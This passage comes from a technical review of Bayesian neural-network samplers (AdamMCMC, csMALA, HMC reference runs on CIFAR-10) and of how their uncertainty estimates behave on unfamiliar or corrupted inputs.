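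Those results come from the most degenerate optima, where the loss is flattest. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test more typical optima only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. In those tests, both preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated $\lambda$, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain, and two samplers with momentum, one of them SGHMC, did best. The preconditioned samplers' advantage in large networks may therefore not extend to typical optima.

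Recovering $\lambda$ is also weak evidence that a sampler gets the spread of predictions right. The estimate depends only on the average loss, so moving along a direction that doesn't change the training loss adds nothing to it. In the two-feature regression example, $\lambda$ is $\frac12$ and comes entirely from the familiar weight. A chain would recover it whether the unfamiliar weight had spread to its full standard deviation of 1 or had not moved at all. Directions that the data constrain weakly do contribute to $\lambda$, but each adds at most $\frac12$ when the loss is quadratic. In a network with millions of weights, a sampler could miss the few directions that determine the spread on an unfamiliar input, and its estimate of $\lambda$ would barely change.

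## MALA built around Adam, tested on a particle-physics classifier

AdamMCMC is a version of MALA whose proposals are Adam optimizer steps with added noise. *AdamMCMC* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a network with 366,160 weights that classifies the products of particle collisions. The method runs the optimizer inside the chain and applies an acceptance test after every update, whereas the mass matrices of Schlager and colleagues use only the statistics left over when training ends.

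The target is a Gibbs posterior,

$$\pi_\lambda(\theta)\ \propto\ e^{-\lambda L(\theta)}\,p(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ is called the inverse temperature. If $L$ is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda=1$, this is the ordinary posterior. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the influence of the data and widens the distribution. The prior is uniform over a bounded region of weight space.

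### Why the test rejects large gradient steps

In ordinary MALA, $h$ sets both the gradient step and the noise. Bieringer and colleagues set them separately, with a learning rate $\gamma$ for the step and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the noise. If $u$ is the update that the optimizer subtracts from the weights, the proposal is

$$\theta'=\theta-u+\sigma\xi .$$

A large update with little noise would follow the loss downhill quickly, but it makes the reverse move very improbable. A step from $\theta'$ also goes downhill, so to get back to $\theta$ the noise would have to cancel that step and cover the original distance as well. If the update is the same at both points,

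$$\log\frac{q(\theta\mid\theta')}{q(\theta'\mid\theta)}=-\frac{2|u|^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac2\sigma\,u^\top\xi .$$

The second term is zero on average. If the update is three times as long as $\sigma$, the first term is $-18$, which multiplies the acceptance ratio by about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. If the update is 0.3 times as long as $\sigma$, the factor is 0.84. A large drop in the loss could make up for the penalty, but near a minimum the loss can't drop much. Raising $\sigma$ reduces the penalty, but too much noise moves the weights to places where the loss is high, and the test rejects the proposal.

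### Noise stretched along the update

Bieringer and colleagues add extra noise in one direction only, along the update. The proposal's covariance becomes

$$\Sigma=\sigma^2 I+\sigma_\Delta^2\,uu^\top ,$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ controls the stretching. The noise still has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction perpendicular to $u$, but along $u$ it has variance $\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2|u|^2$. The average penalty shrinks to

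$$-\frac{2|u|^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2|u|^2},$$

which is never worse than $-2/\sigma_\Delta^2$. With $\sigma_\Delta=2$, for instance, the factor is at least 0.61, however small $\sigma$ is.

The acceptance test needs the determinant and inverse of $\Sigma$, a matrix with 134 billion entries for this network. Because $\Sigma$ differs from a multiple of the identity by a single outer product, both have simple formulas. With $P$ weights,

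$$\det\Sigma=\sigma^{2P}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_\Delta^2|u|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac1{\sigma^2}\Big(I-\frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2|u|^2}\,uu^\top\Big).$$

The sampler can therefore compute the proposal densities from a few dot products, without ever storing the matrix.

Adam's running averages depend on the chain's past, so Bieringer and colleagues treat the weights and the averages together as the chain's state. They use the same averages for the forward and reverse moves, so $u$ is the same in both directions.

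### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem shows that the Gibbs posterior is a long-run distribution of the chain, but for a slightly different algorithm from the one used in the experiments. The theorem's version adds a little Gaussian noise to the running averages and multiplies the acceptance ratio by a correction factor, which depends on the differences between those averages and the gradients at the current and proposed weights. The experiments omit the noise and set the factor to 1. Bieringer and colleagues argue that this is a good approximation after burn-in, when the gradients at both points should be small and close to their long-run average. However, the exact factor divides the gradient differences by the variance of the added noise, so even slight differences matter when the noise is tiny.

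The second theorem bounds how far the distribution of the weights is from the Gibbs posterior after $k$ steps. In total variation distance, which is at most 1, the bound is of order

$$(1-a)^k+b\beta .$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, and $\beta$ is the larger of Adam's two averaging parameters. The first term vanishes as the chain runs, but the second does not. The experiments use $\beta=0.99$, so the bound gives no information unless $b$ is small. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's undated project page, *AdamMCMC*, describes convergence to the exact Gibbs posterior, which is a stronger claim than this theorem supports when $\beta$ is above zero.

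Bieringer and colleagues also remark that $a$ decreases exponentially with the number of weights. The number of steps needed is of order $1/a$. Even if $a$ fell by only 0.1% per added weight, $1/a$ would be around $10^{159}$ for this network. This is a worst-case bound, not a forecast, but it means the theorem can't justify any run of practical length.

### The jet classifier

When a collision produces a quark, the detector records a spray of particles called a jet. The task is to separate top-quark jets from the much more common jets produced by lighter quarks. The training set has 600,000 jets of each kind, and the test set has 400,000 in total. The network, ParticleNet, takes up to 128 particles from each jet and connects each particle to its 16 nearest neighbours.

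Each run had 100 epochs of 2,400 steps, with 512 jets per step. The chain started from random weights, and the first 48 epochs served as both training and burn-in. Bieringer and colleagues then kept one network every five epochs, ten in total. They used minibatches to estimate both the gradient and the loss in the acceptance test. Using the full data for the test at every step would have taken 240,000 passes over the training set instead of about 100.

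The results depended mainly on $\sigma$:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Closely follows Adam, including its overfitting |
| 2 | No overfitting; trains about as fast as SGHMC |
| 1 to 7 | Accuracy falls slightly and the spread rises steadily |
| Above 7 | Accuracy falls further, because the predicted probabilities for top jets drop |
| Above 10 | Acceptance and accuracy both fall strongly |

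At $\sigma=0.2$, the acceptance rate collapsed unless both the directional noise and the momentum were large enough, and accuracy fell too. At $\sigma=2$, the chain worked well without either. The new proposal therefore helps most at noise levels where the chain overfits, as Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge. They consider easier tuning its main benefit. A user can start at low noise, where the chain behaves like Adam, and raise $\sigma$ until the overfitting stops. Without the directional noise, acceptance is poor when $\sigma$ is either very low or very high, so a user can't tell from a low acceptance rate whether to raise or lower it.

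The values of $\sigma$ are hard to interpret as distances. Under the printed formula, $\sigma=2$ would add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every weight, and a trained network would be unlikely to still work after that. The code probably rescales the noise, so it is safer to treat the values as relative settings.

Bieringer and colleagues measured the spread as the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the ten predicted probabilities. The spread was largest for jets the network misclassified, and for these it was already substantial at $\sigma=1$. It was also much larger on jets from JetClass, a broader dataset not used in training. Both results are what a user would want from an uncertainty score, but they don't show how many unfamiliar jets a given threshold would detect, or whether the spread matches that of the posterior.

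### Changing the noise and the temperature

Bieringer and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1,000 and found no strong effect on the spread, though very low values reduced acceptance and accuracy. Raising $\sigma$ increased the spread on both familiar and unfamiliar jets.

A chain at equilibrium should do the opposite, responding to $\lambda$ but not to $\sigma$. The acceptance test makes the long-run distribution independent of the proposal, which is where $\sigma$ enters, whereas $\lambda$ is a parameter of the target. In a Gaussian approximation with a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so it should change by a factor of about 3,200 over this range. Predicted probabilities can't change by that much because they lie between 0 and 1, but they should still respond clearly to $\lambda$.

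The unfamiliar direction of the two-feature regression example shows how a short run produces the observed pattern. Its true standard deviation is 1 when $\lambda=1$. The table gives the spread of the end states of many chains, all started at the peak:

| Setting | After 1,000 steps | At equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($h=0.0001$, $\lambda=1$) | 0.31 | 1 |
| Noise standard deviation doubled | 0.57 | 1 |
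| $\lambda$ reduced to 0.01 | 0.32 | 10 |

After 1,000 steps, the noise nearly doubles the spread and the temperature hardly affects it, whereas at equilibrium only the temperature affects it. A user can therefore test whether a sampler has reached equilibrium by changing one setting at a time, without knowing the true posterior.

The results of Bieringer and colleagues suggest that the ten networks are not fair draws from the Gibbs posterior, though they do not draw this conclusion themselves. AdamMCMC's use of $\lambda$ makes it more plausible. In ordinary MALA, changing $\lambda$ also changes the gradient step, but in AdamMCMC neither the learning rate nor Adam's update contains $\lambda$, so it acts only through the acceptance test. When the test rejects few proposals, the chain behaves much like a noisy optimizer. For a simple gradient step in a direction of curvature $c$, such an optimizer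 settles at a variance of about $\sigma^2/(2\gamma c)$, which depends on the noise and the learning rate but not on $\lambda$. The loss and the spread could then both look stable long before the rejections had shaped the distribution.

Other features of the experiment could also contribute:

- **The minibatch test.** An acceptance test with a noisy loss has a biased long-run distribution. If the amount of noise depends on the length of the proposed step, the bias depends on $\sigma$, even at equilibrium. The samples would then still not represent the Gibbs posterior, but a longer run would not help.
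- **A sum or a mean.** Bieringer and colleagues describe the loss as a sum over jets, but deep-learning software often averages it. With an average, $\lambda=1$ would make a perfect classifier only twice as probable as one that always predicts 50%. An equilibrated chain would then contain mostly useless networks, because they vastly outnumber the good ones. The sampled networks classified well, so the optimizer and not the target must have kept them there.
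- **The bounded uniform prior.** In a direction that doesn't affect the training loss, the posterior fills the allowed region whatever the value of $\lambda$. This could explain a weak response to $\lambda$ on unfamiliar jets. It can't explain why the spread rises with $\sigma$, since an equilibrated chain would fill the region at any noise level.

Longer runs at two noise levels would help distinguish these explanations. The spreads should keep growing and eventually agree if the chains are just too short, but could level off at different values if the minibatch test is the cause.

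### Noise as a calibration control

Bieringer and colleagues regard the effect of $\sigma$ as useful because it lets a user adjust the spread until the uncertainty estimates are calibrated. Choosing $\sigma$ this way is acceptable if suitable data are available, but the result is a tuned uncertainty score. Its justification has to come from the tuning data, because the theory of MALA no longer provides one.

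Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024) did this kind of tuning in *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*. They trained a small generative model, with 2,498 weights, on 10,000 points from a known ring-shaped distribution. From the trained model, they ran five AdamMCMC chains at each of four noise levels and sampled ten networks per chain. They divided the plane into bins and checked how often the interval from the sampled networks contained the true share of points in each bin.

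Low noise gave intervals that were too narrow, and high noise gave intervals that were too wide. Of the four levels, $\sigma=0.1$ was best. Changing $\lambda$ again had very little effect, so it stayed at 1 and only $\sigma$ was tuned. The pattern in the jet experiment therefore also appears in a network about 150 times smaller.

The ring experiment also shows why average calibration can mislead. Variational inference was overconfident at the sharp inner edge of the ring and underconfident farther out, but these errors cancelled, so it looked well calibrated over the whole plane. AdamMCMC was well calibrated or slightly underconfident at every radius, which is evidence in its favour.

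Choosing $\sigma$ this way required knowing the true distribution. A practical application would need a validation region or a large held-out set. The best setting also doesn't transfer between tasks, because the useful range of $\sigma$ varies strongly with the application, dataset size and number of weights. For unfamiliar inputs, there is usually no data to tune on, and as in the regression example, a setting that gives the right spread on familiar inputs can still give the wrong spread on unfamiliar ones.

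### What a minibatch does to the acceptance test

Kasieczka, Trabs and Bieringer name two main problems of Metropolis-corrected chains: poor acceptance rates and acceptance tests that use only part of the data. A minibatch test takes far less computation than a full-data test, but it changes the distribution the chain samples.

For example, suppose a proposal lowers the log posterior by 1, and the proposal rule is symmetric. To leave the posterior unchanged, the sampler must accept this move $e^{-1}=0.37$ times as often as the reverse move. If the minibatch estimate of the change has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 5, the sampler accepts it 0.77 times as often, so a drop of 1 has the effect of a drop of about 0.27. The chain spends too much time at improbable weights, as it would at a higher temperature.

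Kawasaki, Adu-Gyamfi and Holzmann (2022), in *Data Subsampling for Bayesian Neural Networks*, correct this bias with a penalty from computational physics. Let $\delta$ be the estimated increase in the negative log posterior and $s^2$ the variance of that estimate. The sampler accepts with probability

$$\min\big(1,\ e^{-\delta-s^2/2}\big).$$

If the error is Gaussian with known variance, the penalty exactly restores the correct balance between forward and reverse moves. Kawasaki and colleagues tried it on a linear regression with minibatches of two points. The penalized acceptance test matched the exact predictive distribution, while the uncorrected test did not.

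The penalty sharply reduces acceptance. When the true change is zero, the average acceptance probability is 62% for $s=1$, 32% for $s=2$, 5% for $s=4$ and less than one in a million for $s=10$. For the jet classifier, the sampler estimates the change over 1.2 million jets from a minibatch of 512, so $s$ is about 53,000 times the standard deviation of the change for a single jet. Keeping $s$ at 1 would require that standard deviation to be about 0.00002. The steps would have to be extremely small, so the chain would again move slowly. In practice, the sampler also has to estimate the variance, because it is unknown.

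Kawasaki and colleagues also use the minibatch size to control calibration. A variant of their method targets the posterior that a dataset the size of one minibatch would give on average, so smaller minibatches give wider predictions. This resembles tuning $\sigma$, but here the user changes the target on purpose, and an equilibrated chain should reflect the change.

Bieringer and colleagues checked the effect of their minibatch test by running short chains with a full-data test at the same settings. From a random start, the two kinds of chain behaved alike. A full-data chain started from the end of a minibatch chain had almost the same mean and variance of the loss, although it rejected somewhat more proposals. These results are reassuring about the chain's immediate behavior but provide little evidence about its long-run distribution, because small differences in acceptance can add up over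 many steps and networks with the same loss on familiar jets can disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### A corrected minibatch test and its coverage guarantees

A different correction comes from Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*. They first derive what an uncorrected minibatch test samples. Each of the $n$ training examples enters a minibatch independently with probability $\rho$, and the chain keeps the minibatch of the last accepted proposal until it accepts another. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, the long-run density is proportional to

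$$p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(\rho\,e^{-\lambda\ell_i(\theta)/(n\rho)}+1-\rho\Big).$$

They call this a surrogate posterior. No factor can fall below $1-\rho$, however badly the network fits the example. Together, the examples can therefore lower the log density by at most about $n\rho$, the average minibatch size. With 512 jets per minibatch, the limit is about 512 for any $\lambda$. With the full loss and $\lambda=1$, the log density gap between a perfect classifier and one that always predicts 50% would be about 830,000. If AdamMCMC's test behaves similarly, this limit could help explain why raising $\lambda$ had so little effect. It would not explain the weak response at low $\lambda$, where the surrogate is close to the true target.

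The corrected method, csMALA, adds $\log\rho$ to the scaled loss for every example in the minibatch. The long-run density becomes proportional to

$$p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(e^{-\lambda\ell_i(\theta)/n}+1-\rho\Big).$$

For small $\lambda\ell_i/n$, the logarithm of each factor is approximately a constant minus $\lambda\ell_i/\big(n(2-\rho)\big)$. The target is therefore close to a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature $\lambda/(2-\rho)$, and every training example contributes to it. Small minibatches nearly halve the inverse temperature, which the user can offset with a larger $\lambda$.

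For regression, Bieringer and colleagues prove that the excess prediction error has a term of order $Q/n$, up to logarithms, where $Q$ is the number of weights. Without the correction, the term is of order $Q/(n\rho)$. Both bounds concern the quality of a draw from the surrogate posterior.

Bieringer and colleagues also study credible balls, which contain all functions within a certain distance of the posterior mean prediction. The radius is chosen so that the ball holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. They prove that the ball also contains the true function, but only for an enlarged ball whose radius they compute from distances between weights and, for networks with one hidden layer, multiply by $\log n$. They have no such guarantee for the usual ball, whose radius is computed from the predictions themselves, and they describe coverage for Bayesian neural networks as a longstanding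 open problem.

The guarantee would help little in deciding whether to refer an unusual case to a human. It covers exact draws from the surrogate posterior and doesn't show that a finite chain produces them. The distance is also averaged over the training-input distribution, so a function inside the ball can still be badly wrong on a rare or unfamiliar input.

Bieringer and colleagues tested csMALA on a one-dimensional regression problem, with 10,000 training points and a network of 10,401 weights. The chains started from a partly trained network. The table gives the average radius of the 99.5% credible balls, in thousandths:

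| Share of data in each minibatch | MALA, full-data test | Uncorrected minibatch test | csMALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 13.5 | 7.72 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 3.70 | 2.15 |

The correction removes much of the excess, but with 10% of the data the radius is still more than five times that of MALA. The jet experiment used about 0.04% of the data per step, far below either setting. The uncorrected method also used a smaller $\lambda$, in line with the theory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance test.

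Every ball contained the true function in all ten repetitions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the value of $\lambda$ used for MALA corresponds to an assumed noise variance of 0.5, while the true variance was 0.0004. Assuming so much noise should make the posterior far too wide, and wide balls can easily contain the true function.

The implementation also departs from the theory. It multiplies the correction by a factor that it readjusts every 100 steps, and it restarts from the last accepted weights after 100 rejections in a row. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm converges with such a factor.

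### Jets with altered features

The group's most direct test on unfamiliar inputs comes from another physics application. In *Classifier Surrogates*, Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 31,617 weights to imitate a large jet classifier using only five publicly available features of each jet. Outside physicists could use this network without the experiment's internal data, but they would need a warning when their jets differ from the training jets.

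AdamMCMC started from the trained network and ran for another 1,000 epochs. Bieringer and colleagues then took 1,000 test jets and added increasingly large constants to their transverse momentum, energy or number of particles, one feature at a time. They measured the spread as the average gap between the highest and lowest outputs of the sampled networks. The spread rose for all three features with AdamMCMC, but with variational inference it responded only to the number of particles.

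On familiar jets, the two methods were about equally well calibrated and AdamMCMC was slightly more confident, so testing on familiar data alone would not have shown AdamMCMC's advantage. However, the altered jets are easy to recognize as unfamiliar because the constants create unphysical combinations of features. A new kind of jet with ordinary values of all five features might not increase the spread.

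The spread was also high for familiar jets in the region where the two classes overlap, so a large spread doesn't by itself identify an unfamiliar jet. For one example jet, the two methods gave clearly different output distributions. Bieringer and colleagues attribute the difference to the AdamMCMC chain's starting network and note that a longer chain would reduce this dependence. A chain at equilibrium would not depend on its starting network, so this is further evidence that AdamMCMC can give useful warnings before it reaches the posterior.

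The KIT page describes more recent work that uses AdamMCMC on CIFAR-10 to separate uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty due to limited data. KIT reports that the method adds about 15% to Adam's training time on eight GPUs, and that the flatness of the loss around a minimum affects how well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The page gives no figures for inputs outside the dataset. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares several methods on a small two-class problem, using a network with three 32-unit layers. HMC gave the cleanest separation between uncertainty from overlapping classes and uncertainty from missing data.

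## Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on an image classifier as the reference

For a network trained on real photographs, the closest available substitute for the exact posterior is a very long run of a sampler with an acceptance test. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced such a run with HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. They released the samples so that others could compare them with the results of methods that need less computation, and did not propose the run itself as a practical method.

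### The design of the run

The network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Izmailov and colleagues made three changes to give it a well-defined, smooth posterior. They removed batch normalization because it makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation, which raised the acceptance rate, and used no data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). The prior gave every weight a variance of 1/5 (a standard deviation of 0.447).

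The length of each HMC trajectory came from a calculation for a Gaussian. If every weight has standard deviation $\alpha$, frictionless motion swings each weight back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, the position depends only on the random initial momentum, so it is an independent draw. Dividing this length by the step size of 0.00001 gives the number of leapfrog steps:

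$$\frac{\pi\alpha/2}{\text{step size}}=\frac{0.70248}{0.00001}=70{,}248 .$$

Each leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from separate random weights, discarding 50 burn-in samples from each and keeping the next 240. Each sample took roughly an hour. The three chains required about 61 million passes over the data in total, while ordinary training of the same network took 500.

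### What MALA would need at the same step size

A single leapfrog step of size 0.00001 is a MALA proposal with $h=10^{-10}$. In a direction that the data don't constrain, the posterior variance is the prior's 0.2. The correlation between the chain's state and its starting point then shrinks by a factor of $1-h/(2\times0.2)$ per step, and it takes

$$\frac{2\times0.2}{10^{-10}}=4\times10^9$$

steps to fall to 37%. By then, the variance across many chains started at the peak would have reached 86% of its true value. Four billion steps is about 65 times the computation of the entire HMC study. At the speed of that study's hardware, one chain would take six and a half years.

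HMC travels farther because momentum keeps it moving in roughly the same direction for 70,248 steps, so it covers a distance comparable to the prior's width. MALA draws fresh noise at every step, so its distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Along an unconstrained direction, it would cover about 0.0027 in 70,248 steps and about 0.0003, or 0.07% of the prior's standard deviation, in 1,000 steps.

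The four billion is only a rough guide, because MALA might work with a different step size. HMC applies its accept-reject test after a whole trajectory and MALA after each step, so MALA might accept longer steps once it is at equilibrium. In an experiment without rejections, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC's average acceptance probability was 72% at a step size of 0.00001 and 22% at 0.0001. If MALA could use the longer step, the count would fall by a factor of 100, to 40 million, which is still out of reach for most users. A chain that starts at a trained network may instead need shorter steps at first, as Christensen and colleagues showed for simpler targets.

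A preconditioner also changes the count, but the HMC samples give reason to doubt that a diagonal one would help much. For most weights, the standard deviation across the samples was very close to the prior's. A diagonal preconditioner built from these variances would scale nearly every weight by the same amount, leaving MALA almost unchanged. The narrow directions that force the step size down must therefore mostly be combinations of weights. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) examined the released samples and found some of these combinations in the middle of the network, where there were substantial correlations between weights that a diagonal matrix ignores. The estimates for these layers were less certain than those for the small early layers, where the weights were mostly uncorrelated.

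Finally, predictions can settle before the weights do, because many weight settings give the same function. This helps less when an unfamiliar image activates a direction that was constant in training, because the chain must still cross the full width of the prior in that direction.

### Mixing in predictions and in weights

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every predicted class probability on the test images. About 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities had a value below 1.1, as did 98% of the probabilities from a second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. Most weights also had low values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

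Their R-hat follows an older definition without the square root. With three chains of 240 draws, 1.1 on their scale is about 1.04 on the scale used earlier, which is stricter than it looks but looser than the recommended 1.01. The remaining 9% of probabilities could belong largely to images on which the sampled networks disagree, which are the images a referral threshold has to catch. A low R-hat also doesn't prove convergence, since chains stuck on the same plateau can agree.

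Other evidence suggests that each chain explored widely. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. On some test images, the probability of the correct class moved between nearly 0 and nearly 1 along a single chain. The individual networks sampled along the chain were confident, and the uncertainty appeared only when their predictions were averaged. A short chain that stayed near one of these networks could give a confident prediction with almost no spread.

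The R-hat figures cover only ordinary test images. Izmailov and colleagues also compared the average prediction of one chain with that of the other two on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions. The most probable class was the same for 94% of the ordinary images but only 86% of the corrupted ones. The average total variation distance between the two predictions, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose from 0.074 to 0.133.

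Some difference is unavoidable with finite samples. If every sample were an independent draw, and $p_j$ is the posterior predictive probability of class $j$, the expected distance for one image would be at most

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\Big(\frac1{240}+\frac1{480}\Big)}\ \le\ 0.119 .$$

The upper limit assumes that the sampled networks disagree as much as ten classes allow. The observed 0.133 exceeds this limit, so on corrupted images each chain carried less information than 240 independent draws would. Rejected proposals, which repeat the previous network, may account for much of the shortfall. The reference is therefore less precise on these images, even after 20 million gradient evaluations per chain.

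The results on a small regression problem were more encouraging. The training inputs lay in three separate intervals. Two HMC chains gave almost identical predictions, and both showed a wide spread away from the data. But this was a favourable case, because the true function was drawn from the prior.

### How closely cheaper methods match

The next table compares the average predictions of several methods with those of HMC. The samplers other than HMC all use minibatches and have no acceptance test, so none of them is MALA. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

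| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| SGHMC, cyclical, with preconditioner | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
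| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The deep ensemble matched HMC about as closely as SGLD did, although it isn't designed to sample the posterior. The cyclical sampler matched HMC slightly less well on ordinary images with a preconditioner taken from the optimizer RMSProp than without one. The two versions used very different step sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the preconditioner's effect, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement.

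SGLD's accuracy on ordinary images was within 0.3 percentage points of HMC's, but the two methods gave different top classes for more than 8% of those images. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence of fidelity to HMC here. The distance in the table compares averaged predictions, and two sets of networks can have the same average even if the networks in one set disagree with each other much more than those in the other. These results therefore don't establish how well any of the methods reproduces the spread of predictions across networks.

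### Detecting unfamiliar photographs

Izmailov and colleagues then asked the CIFAR-10 network to recognize images from two other datasets as unfamiliar. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. They compared HMC with a deep ensemble and with two specialized detectors. ODIN rescales the network's outputs and slightly perturbs the input, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The table gives the AUROC:

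| Unfamiliar dataset | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

A random house number scored as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 12% of the time with HMC and about 1% of the time with the Mahalanobis method. House numbers look nothing like the training photographs, so this should have been the easier task. HMC did outperform the ensemble, but by a small margin given that it used about 2,000 times as much computation.

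The score for HMC was the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the spread across samples, so mutual information might have done better or worse. The result is still a reason to doubt that a more faithful sampler alone would make detection reliable.

Results with little training data are more favourable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian detection scores with four from ordinary networks, using at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding ordinary ones. Small datasets leave more uncertainty about the weights, so a posterior should help most here.

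### Why the reference run failed on corrupted images

HMC had the lowest accuracy in the table on corrupted images, nearly tied with a single trained network, and it did worse than the single network at high corruption levels. Among the SGHMC variants, the two with cyclical step sizes matched HMC's predictions on corrupted images better and were less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues therefore suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

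The paper on covariate shift, which supplied the earlier example of always-black pixels, gives the cause. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the labels intact. In that paper, Izmailov and colleagues prove that a pixel need not be constant for the problem to arise. Suppose every training input satisfies the same linear equation,

$$c_1x_1+c_2x_2+\dots+c_mx_m=c_0,$$

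and the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. The matching combination of weights and bias then keeps its prior distribution, because it never affects a training prediction. Ordinary training sets the combination to zero, as it does the weights on black pixels.

For instance, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, only the sum of their weights affects the network's output, and the posterior for the difference between the weights stays as wide as the prior. Noise in a test image makes the pixels unequal, and each sampled network multiplies the difference in pixel values by a random number. A convolutional layer has the same weakness when an equation like this holds for the pixels in every small patch of the training images.

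Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along particular directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least badly damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected an ordinarily trained network. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. On digits with altered brightness or added fog, the accuracy of a Bayesian convolutional network with a Laplace prior (which has heavier tails than a Gaussian) fell to chance, while a deep ensemble's stayed above 90%.

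Neither study tested whether the spread could show a user that predictions on these images were unreliable, which is possible even when accuracy is low. Both report accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error, and the calibration results for HMC on corrupted photographs were mixed.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a remedy for the accuracy problem that shows how the two aims can conflict. They give the first layer a prior with covariance $aC+\epsilon I$, where $C$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $a$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along directions where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. This prior improved accuracy on most corruptions, but on some the Bayesian network was still less accurate than a network trained the ordinary way.

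In the two-feature regression example, setting $a=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$ lowers the unfamiliar spread from 1 to 0.01, the same as the familiar spread. A short MALA chain would then reproduce the posterior easily because both directions have the same width, but the posterior would not indicate that the second feature was new.

### What the prior implies far from the data

The prior decides more than the width of a few unseen directions. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, explain its role through infinitely wide networks, whose outputs follow a Gaussian process under suitably scaled priors. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, described by a kernel $k(x,x')$ that gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the variance at a new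 input is

$$k(x^*,x^*)-\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i(x^*)\,k(x^*,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the new input and the training inputs.

Under the common squared-exponential kernel, $k(x^*,x^*)$ is the same everywhere, and $k(x^*,x_i)$ shrinks towards zero as the inputs move apart. The variance is therefore high except near training data, which is what detecting unfamiliar inputs requires.

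The prior variance of a ReLU network's kernel depends on the size of the input, and its covariance doesn't track the distance between inputs. If the network has no biases, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero whatever the weights are. Networks sampled from the prior or the posterior therefore all agree on that input, however much it differs from the training data. With centred pixel values, an all-zero input is a blank image in the average colour. Biases add some variance at that point, but they don't make the prior variance uniform across inputs.

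Henning and colleagues found that finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly to infinite-width ones at moderate widths, but they used low-dimensional inputs, so the agreement may not extend to photographs. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) reports systematic differences between finite-width posteriors and the Gaussian-process predictions, including tails heavier or lighter than a Gaussian's. We therefore can't use the infinite-width argument to predict the posterior spread of a particular ResNet.

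Some architectures avoid the problems of the ReLU kernel. D'Angelo and Henning describe networks, for example with cosine activations, whose kernels behave much like the squared-exponential one. They also argue that generalizing well can conflict with being uncertain away from the data. A network generalizes well when its prior favours functions that extend the pattern in the data to new inputs. Such functions tend to agree on those inputs, but high uncertainty there requires them to disagree. A prior designed for good predictions can therefore reduce the uncertainty that would flag unfamiliar inputs, as the input-covariance prior does in the regression example.

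### Posterior temperature

Some users change the posterior itself by adding a temperature $T$:

$$\pi_T(\theta)\propto\big(p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}.$$

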